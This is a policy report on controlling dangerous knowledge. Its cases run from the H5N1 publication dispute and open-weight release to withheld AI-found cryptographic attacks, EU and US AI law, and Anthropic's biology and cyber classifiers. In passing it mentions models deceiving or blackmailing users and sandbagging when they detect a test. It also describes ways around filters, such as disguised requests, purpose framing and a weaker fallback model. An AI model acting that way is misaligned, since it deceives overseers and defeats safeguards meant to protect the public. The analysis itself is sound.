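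Supporters of publication argued that people who monitor bird flu could look for the dangerous mutations in wild viruses, and that other scientists could work on vaccines. Nobody is known to have misused either paper. That is mildly reassuring, but critics had argued that misuse could be catastrophic, not that it was likely in any particular year.

### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government separately objected that Fouchier needed an export licence to send the manuscript to a journal in Washington. The EU's export list covers dangerous strains of bird flu and the technology for producing them, and the government treated the manuscript as such technology.

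In April 2012, Fouchier said, "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript", according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He then applied for one and got it. Otherwise, he might have faced up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The Erasmus Medical Center still went to court to overturn the principle that scientists need export licences for research.

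The case depended on two exemptions in European export law, which does not control information already in the public domain or basic scientific research. *Don't let fear of bioweapons kill off science* (2013) quotes the definition of basic research as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". Fouchier said his work qualified for both exemptions because his methods were well known and he wanted to understand how H5N1 might become transmissible between mammals.

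In September 2013 the District Court of North Holland rejected both arguments. It held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal" and so went beyond basic research, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. The court also said that it should read the exceptions strictly, and that scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic. It rejected the public-domain argument, reasoning that Fouchier had combined known techniques to get a new result. *Don't let fear of bioweapons kill off science* objects that the court treated him as though he meant to use the virus rather than understand it.

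The complaint is fair about Fouchier's motives, but a reader of the paper could follow the method whatever he had wanted it for. A test based on the researcher's aim uses the wrong person's purpose, because the purposes that matter for safety are those of readers, which no court could examine in advance.

The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in July 2015 without settling the question. It said the lower court should never have taken the case, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it. The Dutch government nevertheless told a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention the next month that the proceedings had vindicated its approach.

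#### Why published information is exempt

The public-domain exemption is based on marginal risk, the harm an item adds to what people could already do. Once anyone can read something, requiring a licence to send it abroad burdens honest people without stopping others from getting it. But this reasoning doesn't help decide whether to restrict the first publication of a new result, which is the only point when a control could work.

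American export law exempts more research. The Export Administration Regulations exempt information that is available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution, as well as manuscripts that authors send to editors or reviewers with the intention of publishing them. They also exempt "fundamental research", which depends largely on whether the researchers intend to publish and have not accepted restrictions on doing so. Fouchier's manuscript would probably have needed no export licence under these rules, even though its contents would have been the same.

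The American approach is easier to apply because a university can check its contracts for publication restrictions, and nobody has to decide what counts as a practical aim. It also lifts the control from research that is meant to be public. A scientist may need a licence to share a worrying result in confidence with one foreign colleague, but may not need one if they intend to publish it. Publishing has benefits that a private transfer lacks, since defenders get the information too, but the exemption applies even when the risk outweighs those benefits.

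The Dutch authorities could instead have licensed the details only for named recipients, such as laboratories working on flu vaccines, which would have let them check each recipient. This would probably have worked for a handful of laboratories for a limited time, but flu surveillance involves many institutions, including some in countries where H5N1 is common and to which export officials might be reluctant to send the details.

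### Open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights is as hard to undo as publishing a paper, but a model is more useful to someone who lacks expertise. People have to understand a paper to apply it, but they can ask a model to explain its answers and help correct mistakes. A model can also do many unrelated things, so one release decision covers translation, medical advice, software and biology.

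Kapoor and colleagues based their case for assessing marginal risk on five features that distinguish open-weight models: more people can get them, users can customise them more, users can run them on their own machines, developers cannot withdraw access, and their use is harder to monitor. The first three produce most of the benefits. Users can decide for themselves what a model should and shouldn't do, companies can build products without depending on a few suppliers, and scientists can look inside a model and repeat each other's experiments. The same features also make misuse harder to stop.

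"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes assessing each kind of misuse separately, and its trial assessments of software flaws and fake sexual images had different results. This is a good way to study the problem, but a developer can't release a model for the low-risk purposes only, so whoever decides on release has to combine the separate assessments into a single judgement.

OpenAI ran one of the more thorough tests before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues further trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, assuming that a well-resourced attacker would do the same. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level. It might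 slightly increase what people could do in biology with open models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI treated these findings as a reason to release the models.

Testing a modified model is the right approach, because people can remove an open model's safeguards by training it further, and the developer can't stop them. A regulator would therefore learn little about the risk of release from a test of how often the model refuses requests as shipped. But OpenAI could only estimate what attackers could do with the methods of 2025. Training methods and tools keep improving after a release, and people can use them to improve models they have already downloaded.

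Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Many of the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. In Anthropic's tests of June 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 was among the models that could reproduce the disputed findings from Fable 5. An American developer that withholds a model only slightly better than the open ones may protect people for just a few months.

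#### Release or withhold

The best argument for release starts from that short delay. If an equally able model is already public, withholding another one prevents little misuse and denies honest users its benefits. Some of these benefits depend on the same lack of control that worries critics. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone. No company or government can suddenly cut off people who run a downloaded model, the way Fable 5's users were cut off in June. Outside researchers also need weights to study how models work and how safeguards fail, and a developer may not want to publish that research about its own product.

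The argument for withholding weights is strongest for the first open model to reach a dangerous ability. No other open model has that ability, so the release's marginal risk is the full risk of the ability, and the developer can't take the weights back if its risk estimate is wrong. A company that serves a model from its own computers can start with a small group of users, watch for misuse and add safeguards, but it can't do this once people have downloaded the weights. Delaying an open release by even three months may be enough to fix the software flaws found with the closed version.

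The arguments for and against releasing weights mostly apply to different models. There is a good case for releasing a model that trails its open rivals in every dangerous subject, whatever its absolute capability, although a series of such releases can still raise the total risk. If a model leads in one of those subjects, its developer would do better to offer hosted access first and use the time to test it. The decision is difficult when the lead is small, because measurements are not precise enough to show whether it matters.

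### Removing knowledge before release

A developer can also change the model itself by removing documents on a hazardous subject from its training data. This is meant to keep the model from learning the material, so that nobody can recover it simply by removing the model's refusals. The advisory board had a similar idea when it wanted to cut the methods out of the H5N1 papers.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents about biological threats from a training dataset, then trained a series of models on it from scratch. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One version of the filter used a list of keywords to find suspicious documents and a small classifier to check those more carefully. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The models did worse on questions about biological threats and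 showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (word fragments), more than ten times what safeguards added after training had survived. This matters for open weights because the protection can hold even when users modify the model. OpenAI also filtered gpt-oss's training data for some hazardous material, especially in biology.

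The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might get around the protection by looking the information up. Filtering therefore works best for information that is hard to find elsewhere.

Filtering training data also suits some subjects better than others. Much of what a model needs to know about biological weapons is specialised, and a programmer or a novelist would hardly miss it. Hacking requires much the same skills as writing and repairing software, so removing them would make the model far less useful to its main customers. Even in biology, a vaccine researcher may need the very documents that the filter removed, and would have to use a closed model with access controls instead. A developer can release a filtered model publicly and perhaps offer an unfiltered one with restricted access, but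 it must still decide which knowledge to filter out.

### Cryptographic findings withheld in 2026

Cryptographers normally publish attacks, because people trust a cipher only after it has survived many attempts to break it. During 2026, AI models found attacks so quickly that the models' developers had to decide which ones to publish. The developers judged each finding separately, which is much more precise than labelling a whole model or field of research.

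| Finding | Danger to systems in use | What the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's quantum attack on elliptic curves, March | None until much larger quantum computers exist | The result, with the method withheld |
| Anthropic's attacks on HAWK and a weakened form of AES, July | None | The attacks |
| Anthropic's work on lattices, November | None at present, because the attack needs far too much computation | The results, after a preview for outside experts |
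| Weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found separately, announced in December | No immediate threat, but the systems are in use | Only that the weaknesses exist |

HAWK was a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and AES is the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explains that the July attacks did not affect any production system, so publishing them did not give attackers a way to break one.

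The lattice results needed slightly more care. Lattices are mathematical structures used in several new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic showed its results to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later alongside an independent review, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The reviewers found that, against the current standards, the new attack would need vastly more computation than older attacks that were already far from feasible. They recommended continuing the move to the new standards and asked AI companies to share failed attacks too, since a serious attempt that fails gives some reason to trust the system.

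In a joint statement with OpenAI, published on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that the two companies' researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards. Three days earlier, NSA, the American codebreaking agency, and two other federal offices had said in a statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

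#### How long a finding stays secret

Google's experience in March suggests that withholding a method may not delay others for long. The company announced that a quantum computer with 1,175 logical qubits, its basic units of information, could break a common form of elliptic-curve cryptography. Experts had thought this would take at least 20 times as many. Google kept the algorithm secret but published a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that someone has a solution without revealing it.

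Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. The proof also had a flaw that let outside researchers "prove" plainly false statements, and Google had to correct it in April. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* that by October a public design for one central step of the attack used 893 qubits and stayed within the limit Google had published for another resource. When researchers announce that something is possible and publish a figure for it, they give others a target and a good reason to try.

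The December statements included no such number, but people started guessing. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects several of the guesses. The cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms the NSA had flagged that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard something similar from a source. A capable attacker can follow the same clues, while the engineers who have to replace these systems don't know which to replace first. Soghoian worries that they will rush the work and cause outages.

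#### Slowing the research itself

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that government officials also asked the companies to pause the research that produces such findings, partly for fear that China could steal it. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had paused. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already shut the research down, and had proposed that any further work require security clearances and give the agency a "first look" at the results.

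Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure of anything that threatens systems in use, especially when people need time to fix them, but she opposes slowing discovery (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She writes that cryptography is strong largely because researchers have attacked it in the open for decades, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few companies. As the article discloses, her company sells encryption products, so it stands to gain if organisations spend more on cryptography.

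Her argument works well against the idea that a pause would keep adversaries from making the same discoveries, but less well against the fear of theft, because a thief can steal a discovery without being able to make it. Better security at the companies would address that fear more directly than a pause, and according to the joint statement, both companies have tightened security around their most capable models. A pause would also stop harmless research, such as the lattice work, which produced new evidence that some post-quantum systems are sound.

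Withholding particular findings is easier to defend because the secrecy can have an end date. Organisations can replace a weak cipher, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. The H5N1 papers had no such date, since nobody could replace the human immune system. Replacing a cipher doesn't protect encrypted messages that someone has already recorded, because they can keep the copies and read them once the method of breaking the cipher becomes known.

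## AI laws and company policies that classify models or uses

Anthropic and OpenAI could study each cryptographic weakness before deciding what to publish, but legislators have to write rules for models that don't exist yet. They must decide whether to regulate the models, their uses, or the companies that build them. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates both models and uses.

### Uses and models in the EU AI Act

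Article 5 of the Act bans some uses, including social scoring and inferring employees' emotions at work other than for medical or safety reasons. The Act classifies some others as "high-risk". Some of these are in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The rest are on a list of sensitive uses, such as analysing CVs, marking exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, keep records and make sure that a person can oversee it.

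Chatbots did not fit this scheme, because people use the same chatbot for many purposes. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the EU "scrambled" to change the Act to cover generative models. The EU added separate duties for general-purpose models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. Developers must document these models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

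The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must also test such a model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in this class even though it is above the threshold. The European Commission can also add a model below it, for instance because many businesses use that model.

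Companies can build products in several other classes on the same model. The table follows a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Model or product | Class | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | General-purpose, presumed systemic risk | Duties apply, and the Commission can fine the developer |
| Tool that infers employees' moods for their manager | Prohibited | Banned since February 2025 |
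| App that makes intimate images of people without their consent | Prohibited | Banned since 2 December 2026 |
| Tool that ranks job applicants | High-risk | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| Customer-service chatbot | Transparency duty | Must make clear that it is an AI |
| Spam filter | None of these | No specific duties |

Two of these dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment banned the image apps in the table, along with systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It also postponed the high-risk rules, most of which were due to start in August 2026. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains that the rules now start in December 2027 for the listed uses and in 2028 for regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendment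 also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. In late 2026, the EU enforces its rules on powerful models but not yet its rules on high-risk uses. European discrimination and data-protection laws still apply to a biased hiring tool.

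A list of uses can also be too broad. The EU AI Act puts software that ranks applicants for a bakery's Saturday job in the same class as software that screens graduate applicants for a multinational. It exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task. But it never exempts a system that profiles people, and software that ranks applicants usually does.

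### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the European threshold, so the model in the table would not bring its developer under the law. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have the most duties, and must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

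California's law leaves most of the content of a safety framework to the developer. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for failing to meet a common standard (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). New York and Illinois have also passed laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

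Other state measures regulate "consequential decisions", such as who gets a job, a loan or insurance, regardless of which model a company uses to make them. Colorado passed such a law in 2024 but delayed its start. Texas considered a similar bill, HB 1709, until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs and services.

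Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, show how far that bill might have reached. When a company advertises a job on social media, the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, which affects who can apply. The company might therefore have needed an impact assessment just to post it. It might also have needed one to draft the job description with a chatbot. Their example is a small business, which they say the bill would have exempted as a user, but the reasoning holds for a larger one. A court might have rejected this reading as absurd, but a cautious employer would have had to pay a lawyer for advice.

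Texas later passed a narrower law that mainly forbids developing or using AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as unlawful discrimination. The intent requirement excludes the job advertisement, but it also excludes a hiring tool that discriminates by accident.

### Three bills in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on the most advanced models, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones.

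The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, in effect writing the Trump administration's current practice into law. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to check the models.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, even internal. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI, the government's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They consider SAFE the strongest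 of the three. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

None of these bills would override stronger state laws. An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have overridden for three years state laws that specifically regulate model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Whether a state law stayed in force could then have depended on whether it regulated models or uses.

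### Uses, models or developers

#### Regulating use

Matt Perault works for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues that the law has always regulated how people use technology rather than how they develop it. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, prosecutors charge the attacker, and no special law governs how to make hammers. Legislators likewise did not regulate the protocols behind websites and email, but held people responsible for how they used them.

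Perault thinks rules on development would also fail to protect consumers directly. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI, so he would rather train prosecutors to handle such cases than classify models by the mathematics used to build them. He also argues that complicated rules require lawyers whom large companies can afford and start-ups can't, which would leave consumers with fewer products. His employer would benefit from this policy, but his point about legal costs is sound. *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, an essay in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, takes the same side.

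Perault's recommendation is very different from HB 1709, although both count as regulating use. He mostly wants to punish harmful conduct, which would require no paperwork from an employer advertising a job. Punishment works reasonably well for fraud, where victims can complain and courts can order compensation, but less well when an attacker is abroad or the damage is too great for anyone to pay for. The hammer analogy also fits an open-weight model better than one that its developer can monitor and withdraw.

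#### Regulating models before anyone uses them

Supporters of rules on models argue that such rules burden a few developers and leave everyone else free to use the technology as they like. They can also point to harms that might occur before there is any use to regulate. A model might learn during training to deceive people, or a foreign government might steal it from the company's computers. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a model's development and storage as well as its use.

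Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of this argument. Users usually can't detect a dangerous tendency that a model acquired in training, and they may be harmed by it. A law that places duties on users makes little sense if the AI system might blackmail them.

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have regulated models directly. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Most supporters saw the compute threshold as a rough way to identify the next generation of models and did not claim that models became dangerous at exactly that point.

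#### Regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the few companies at the frontier instead of models above a compute threshold. Their objection to such thresholds starts with o1, which OpenAI released shortly before the veto of SB 1047. The model worked through a problem at length before answering, and did better when it had more computing power to do so. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count that extra computing. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's limit, yet it beat many larger models at mathematics and programming.

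Even measuring training compute requires awkward decisions. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count the compute used to write it. The regulator would also have to decide how to treat failed training runs and models that keep learning after release. States could decide differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

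A law that names dangerous abilities directly could avoid these problems, but if finding such an ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for it. Danger can also come from a combination of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with one model that is a highly skilled agent but lacks secret information about biological threats, and a weaker model that has some of it. Together, the two could pose a serious risk that neither poses alone.

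Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore suggest covering any company that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. Regulators could require such a company to report new capabilities regularly, without having to define when an updated model becomes a new one. They could also examine how it vets staff and guards its secrets. Many rules for banks work this way, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts can already treat related firms as one.

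The idea of regulating developers instead of individual models has had some influence. Rep. Obernolte's office described the July version of the FRONTIER Act as tying coverage to substantial investment in AI research and development. SB 53 combines the two approaches. Its coverage depends partly on a model's training compute, but its duties extend to how the developer manages itself.

The main weakness of regulating only large developers is that dangerous abilities may spread to other developers' models. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, beyond making society more resilient to misuse. These abilities may spread quickly, since open-weight models have closely followed the best closed ones. Still, new dangers would probably appear first at the regulated companies, which would give the government some warning.

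### How company thresholds work

AI companies had written capability thresholds into their own policies before most of these laws existed. Each threshold describes an ability that would make a model dangerous without extra protection. Companies test each new model. If it has reached a threshold, or they can't rule that out, they add safeguards such as blocking more requests or guarding the weights more closely. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found capability thresholds in nine of twelve company policies. Nine policies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

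OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set similar lower thresholds for biological weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level when it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. The fixed date keeps the baseline from rising as newer models are released. Anthropic's threshold concerns help to people with basic technical backgrounds, and Google DeepMind's concerns help to actors with low to medium resources.

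Companies often apply safeguards before they are sure a model has reached the capability threshold that requires them. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its High threshold in biology but treated the model as if it did. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4. This is sensible where testing is imprecise, but it makes the use of safeguards depend on how much doubt each company tolerates.

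The wording of Anthropic's higher threshold is also a problem. The threshold concerns help for expert-backed teams pursuing weapons that could kill far more people than past catastrophes did. In April 2026 the company conceded that, if the threshold was read literally, "many models already" gave significant help of this kind. It said this language did not match the risks it was worried about and that it would probably revise the wording.

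Policies on hacking differed more. OpenAI had two thresholds based on what a model could do, Google DeepMind had one based on added harm, and Anthropic had dropped the category from its policy in February 2026. That April, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added the safeguards its policy required. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 at a simulated attack, and Anthropic restricted its Mythos models even though its policy had no formal threshold for hacking. A company can act without a threshold, but outsiders then have no prior commitment against which to judge its decision.

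### Expected harm from cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders could check. For misuse, they would base these on expected harm, the average harm a model would add in a year, and calculate it separately for each way of releasing the model. They intend the calculation to help set capability thresholds and show how well safeguards would have to work, but not to decide releases by itself.

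The yearly harm from each kind of attack is calculated as the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success. The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, and divides that sum among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware against large companies, for example, the estimate is 50,000 attempts, of which half succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion.

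They then assume that a model like Mythos Preview would lead to 10% more of these attempts and that 60% of the extra attempts would succeed. That adds 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. The total for all ten kinds is $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model through the developer's servers. For other kinds of release, they multiply the harm from each kind of attacker by an estimate of how much access that attacker would have.

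| Release | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted access for verified users | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | Less than $0.01 billion |

The paper compares these results with $1 billion, the damage figure in SB 53. To keep damage below that figure, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release gives them. With a target stated this way, an auditor can ask how often identity checks fail or how easily users get around the filters. The same model can be acceptable under one kind of release and unacceptable under another, which a threshold based only on capability can't account for.

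The figures are weak. Anterola and colleagues chose the multipliers themselves and call them illustrative priors. The estimate for cybercrime could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, although public access exceeds $1 billion across that range. The 60% success rate comes from a simulated attack, and multiplying their estimates for each stage of a similar attack gives only 8.4%.

The calculation counts only additional attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 ransomware attempts from 50% to 60%, that would add another $20 billion. The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from phishing and other common attacks, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

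The comparison with $1 billion is a bigger problem, because in SB 53 that sum is the damage from a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small frauds. Under the same assumptions about common attacks, a model that never completes the simulated attack still adds about $50 billion. It would fail the test almost as badly as Mythos Preview, so the test does little to identify which models need special treatment.

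#### A trigger based on a simulated attack

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed threshold on a test rather than on these sums. In the test, an AI must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed none of its ten attempts. Two months later, GPT-5.5 completed two of ten and Mythos Preview completed six. The lowest threshold would require extra safeguards once a model's completion rate was distinguishable from zero. Higher thresholds would cover finding software flaws and breaking into well-defended targets.

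The rule fixes the model's computing budget at 100 million tokens per attempt, because models do better with larger budgets. To avoid acting on one lucky success, it requires the lower end of a statistical confidence interval to be above zero. But the rule uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, and a single success always puts its lower end above zero. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%. To guard against luck, a regulator would have to require a higher minimum or more than one success.

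### Why the biological evidence is too thin

The same method produces no figure for biological weapons. Cybercrime happens constantly, so analysts can compare an estimate with real losses. Specialists can estimate how often people attempt sophisticated biological attacks, how often the attacks succeed and how much harm they usually do, but such attacks are too rare for anyone to check the estimates.

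Tests of AI models cover only part of what it takes to make a weapon. Models have reached the top of some tests of planning knowledge, and on a test of practical virology questions the best model scored about 52%, compared with 22% for experts. An attacker would also have to obtain materials and do difficult physical work. If a novice has a 50% chance of making a sound plan and a 0.1% chance of carrying it out, perfect advice on planning would raise the overall chance only from 0.05% to 0.1%. This is less reassuring if an attacker has several ways around a difficult stage, or if automated laboratories make the physical work easier.

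Trials that cover more of the path have given unclear results. In Anthropic's trials, Opus 4 raised participants' scores to 1.82 times those of people without it, and Opus 4.5 raised them to 1.97 times, just short of the company's warning level of 2. The later Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and no confidence intervals were published, so the differences may be due to chance. A model might also perform worse because it detects that it is being tested.

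Anterola and colleagues found no single biological test that covers the whole path, still has room for scores to rise, and has been validated by several groups. They therefore say a future threshold should measure added success at the difficult physical stages, but leave its value open until specialists have estimated the effect at each stage.

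## Access to AI by request and by verified user

Companies already use safety filters and access for verified users, the two measures that Anterola and colleagues compared. A developer that runs a model on its own computers sees each request and knows which account sent it, so it can refuse some requests and limit some tasks to certain customers.

### Filtering by topic

Fable 5's biology filter uses safety classifiers, as its cybersecurity filter does. Anthropic writes rules about which biology content to stop, produces examples from those rules and trains the classifiers on the examples. When a classifier detects such content, a less capable model answers instead. The filter can err by rerouting a harmless request (a false positive) or by letting a dangerous one through (a false negative).

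At its launch in June 2026, Fable 5 rerouted almost all biology requests to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's tests had shown that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that was unavailable elsewhere. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Releasing it with the broad filter let programmers use Fable 5 straight away, though someone asking about a blood test got the weaker model. This was reasonable, since that person still got an answer.

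Precision is hard in biology because beneficial and harmful projects share many steps. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply.

Anthropic places biology requests on a spectrum from clearly harmless, through dual-use research, to clearly harmful. The filter blocks everything beyond a certain point, which is set some way into the harmless range as a safety margin because the classifier is imprecise. The filter will therefore probably still block a dangerous question that looks a little more harmless than it is, perhaps because someone has disguised it.

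On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower margin. It had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the retrained classifier rerouted about 85% fewer biology-related requests. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results and symptoms, teach biology and give doctors more help. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists and drug developers couldn't use Fable 5 for their work.

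#### What the 85% figure leaves out

The figure counts reroutings, so it gives almost no information about dangerous requests that the filter missed. Switching the filter off would reduce reroutings by 100% and miss every dangerous request. Suppose the old filter rerouted 100,000 requests, ten of them from people planning harm, and the new one reroutes 15,000, including all ten. That is an 85% reduction. If the new filter missed those ten but rerouted the same harmless requests, the reduction would be 85.01%.

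Anthropic could reroute fewer harmless requests by moving the blocking point, which would also let more dangerous requests through, or by making the classifier better at separating the two, which could avoid that. Anthropic reports that it did both, and that it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no rate. To judge whether the new version misses more, an outsider would need to know what share of dangerous test requests, including disguised ones, each version caught. In the earlier example of ten malicious users among 10,000, a check that let through more than about 18% of the malicious users did worse than a ban.

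It is also unclear which requests the 85% reduction covers. In August, Anthropic applied the figure to biology-related reroutings across its products. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second description is narrower and fits better with a policy under which a toxicologist would have noticed little change.

According to the same announcement, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Blocking those searches had been correct under the old rules, so the 60% reflects both greater accuracy and looser rules.

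#### The cost to users

Anthropic sells the same model with two levels of safeguards, and comparing their scores gives a rough measure of how much the stricter safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a gap of only 0.7 percentage points between their successors on a test of scientific research. These scores are averages over many kinds of task, so they greatly understate the loss for a virologist whose every request goes to a weaker model.

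Rerouting also protects people only as well as the weaker model's own safeguards do. Opus 5 answers the biology questions that Fable 5 reroutes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user who had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for a study of how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. Opus 5's classifiers did not block the work because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Rerouting withholds the best help available, but a determined scientist may still get a lot of help from the weaker model.

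### Filtering by technical content

A topic filter works poorly for cybersecurity because attackers and defenders discuss the same topics. Judging requests by their stated purpose works no better. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes two requests for identical actions with different opening remarks. Three leading models refused one and carried out the other. Since an attacker can write any opening, the framework scores what the model would do and ignores the user's explanation.

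The disputed request supplied the login details for a company's cloud account. It asked the model to search all the stored files for names suggesting passwords or keys, download those files and clear the previous day's activity logs. Security experts scored it as follows:

| Dimension | What it measures | Score for this request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of an attack the model would perform | Meaningful, since it would carry out the main steps of a theft |
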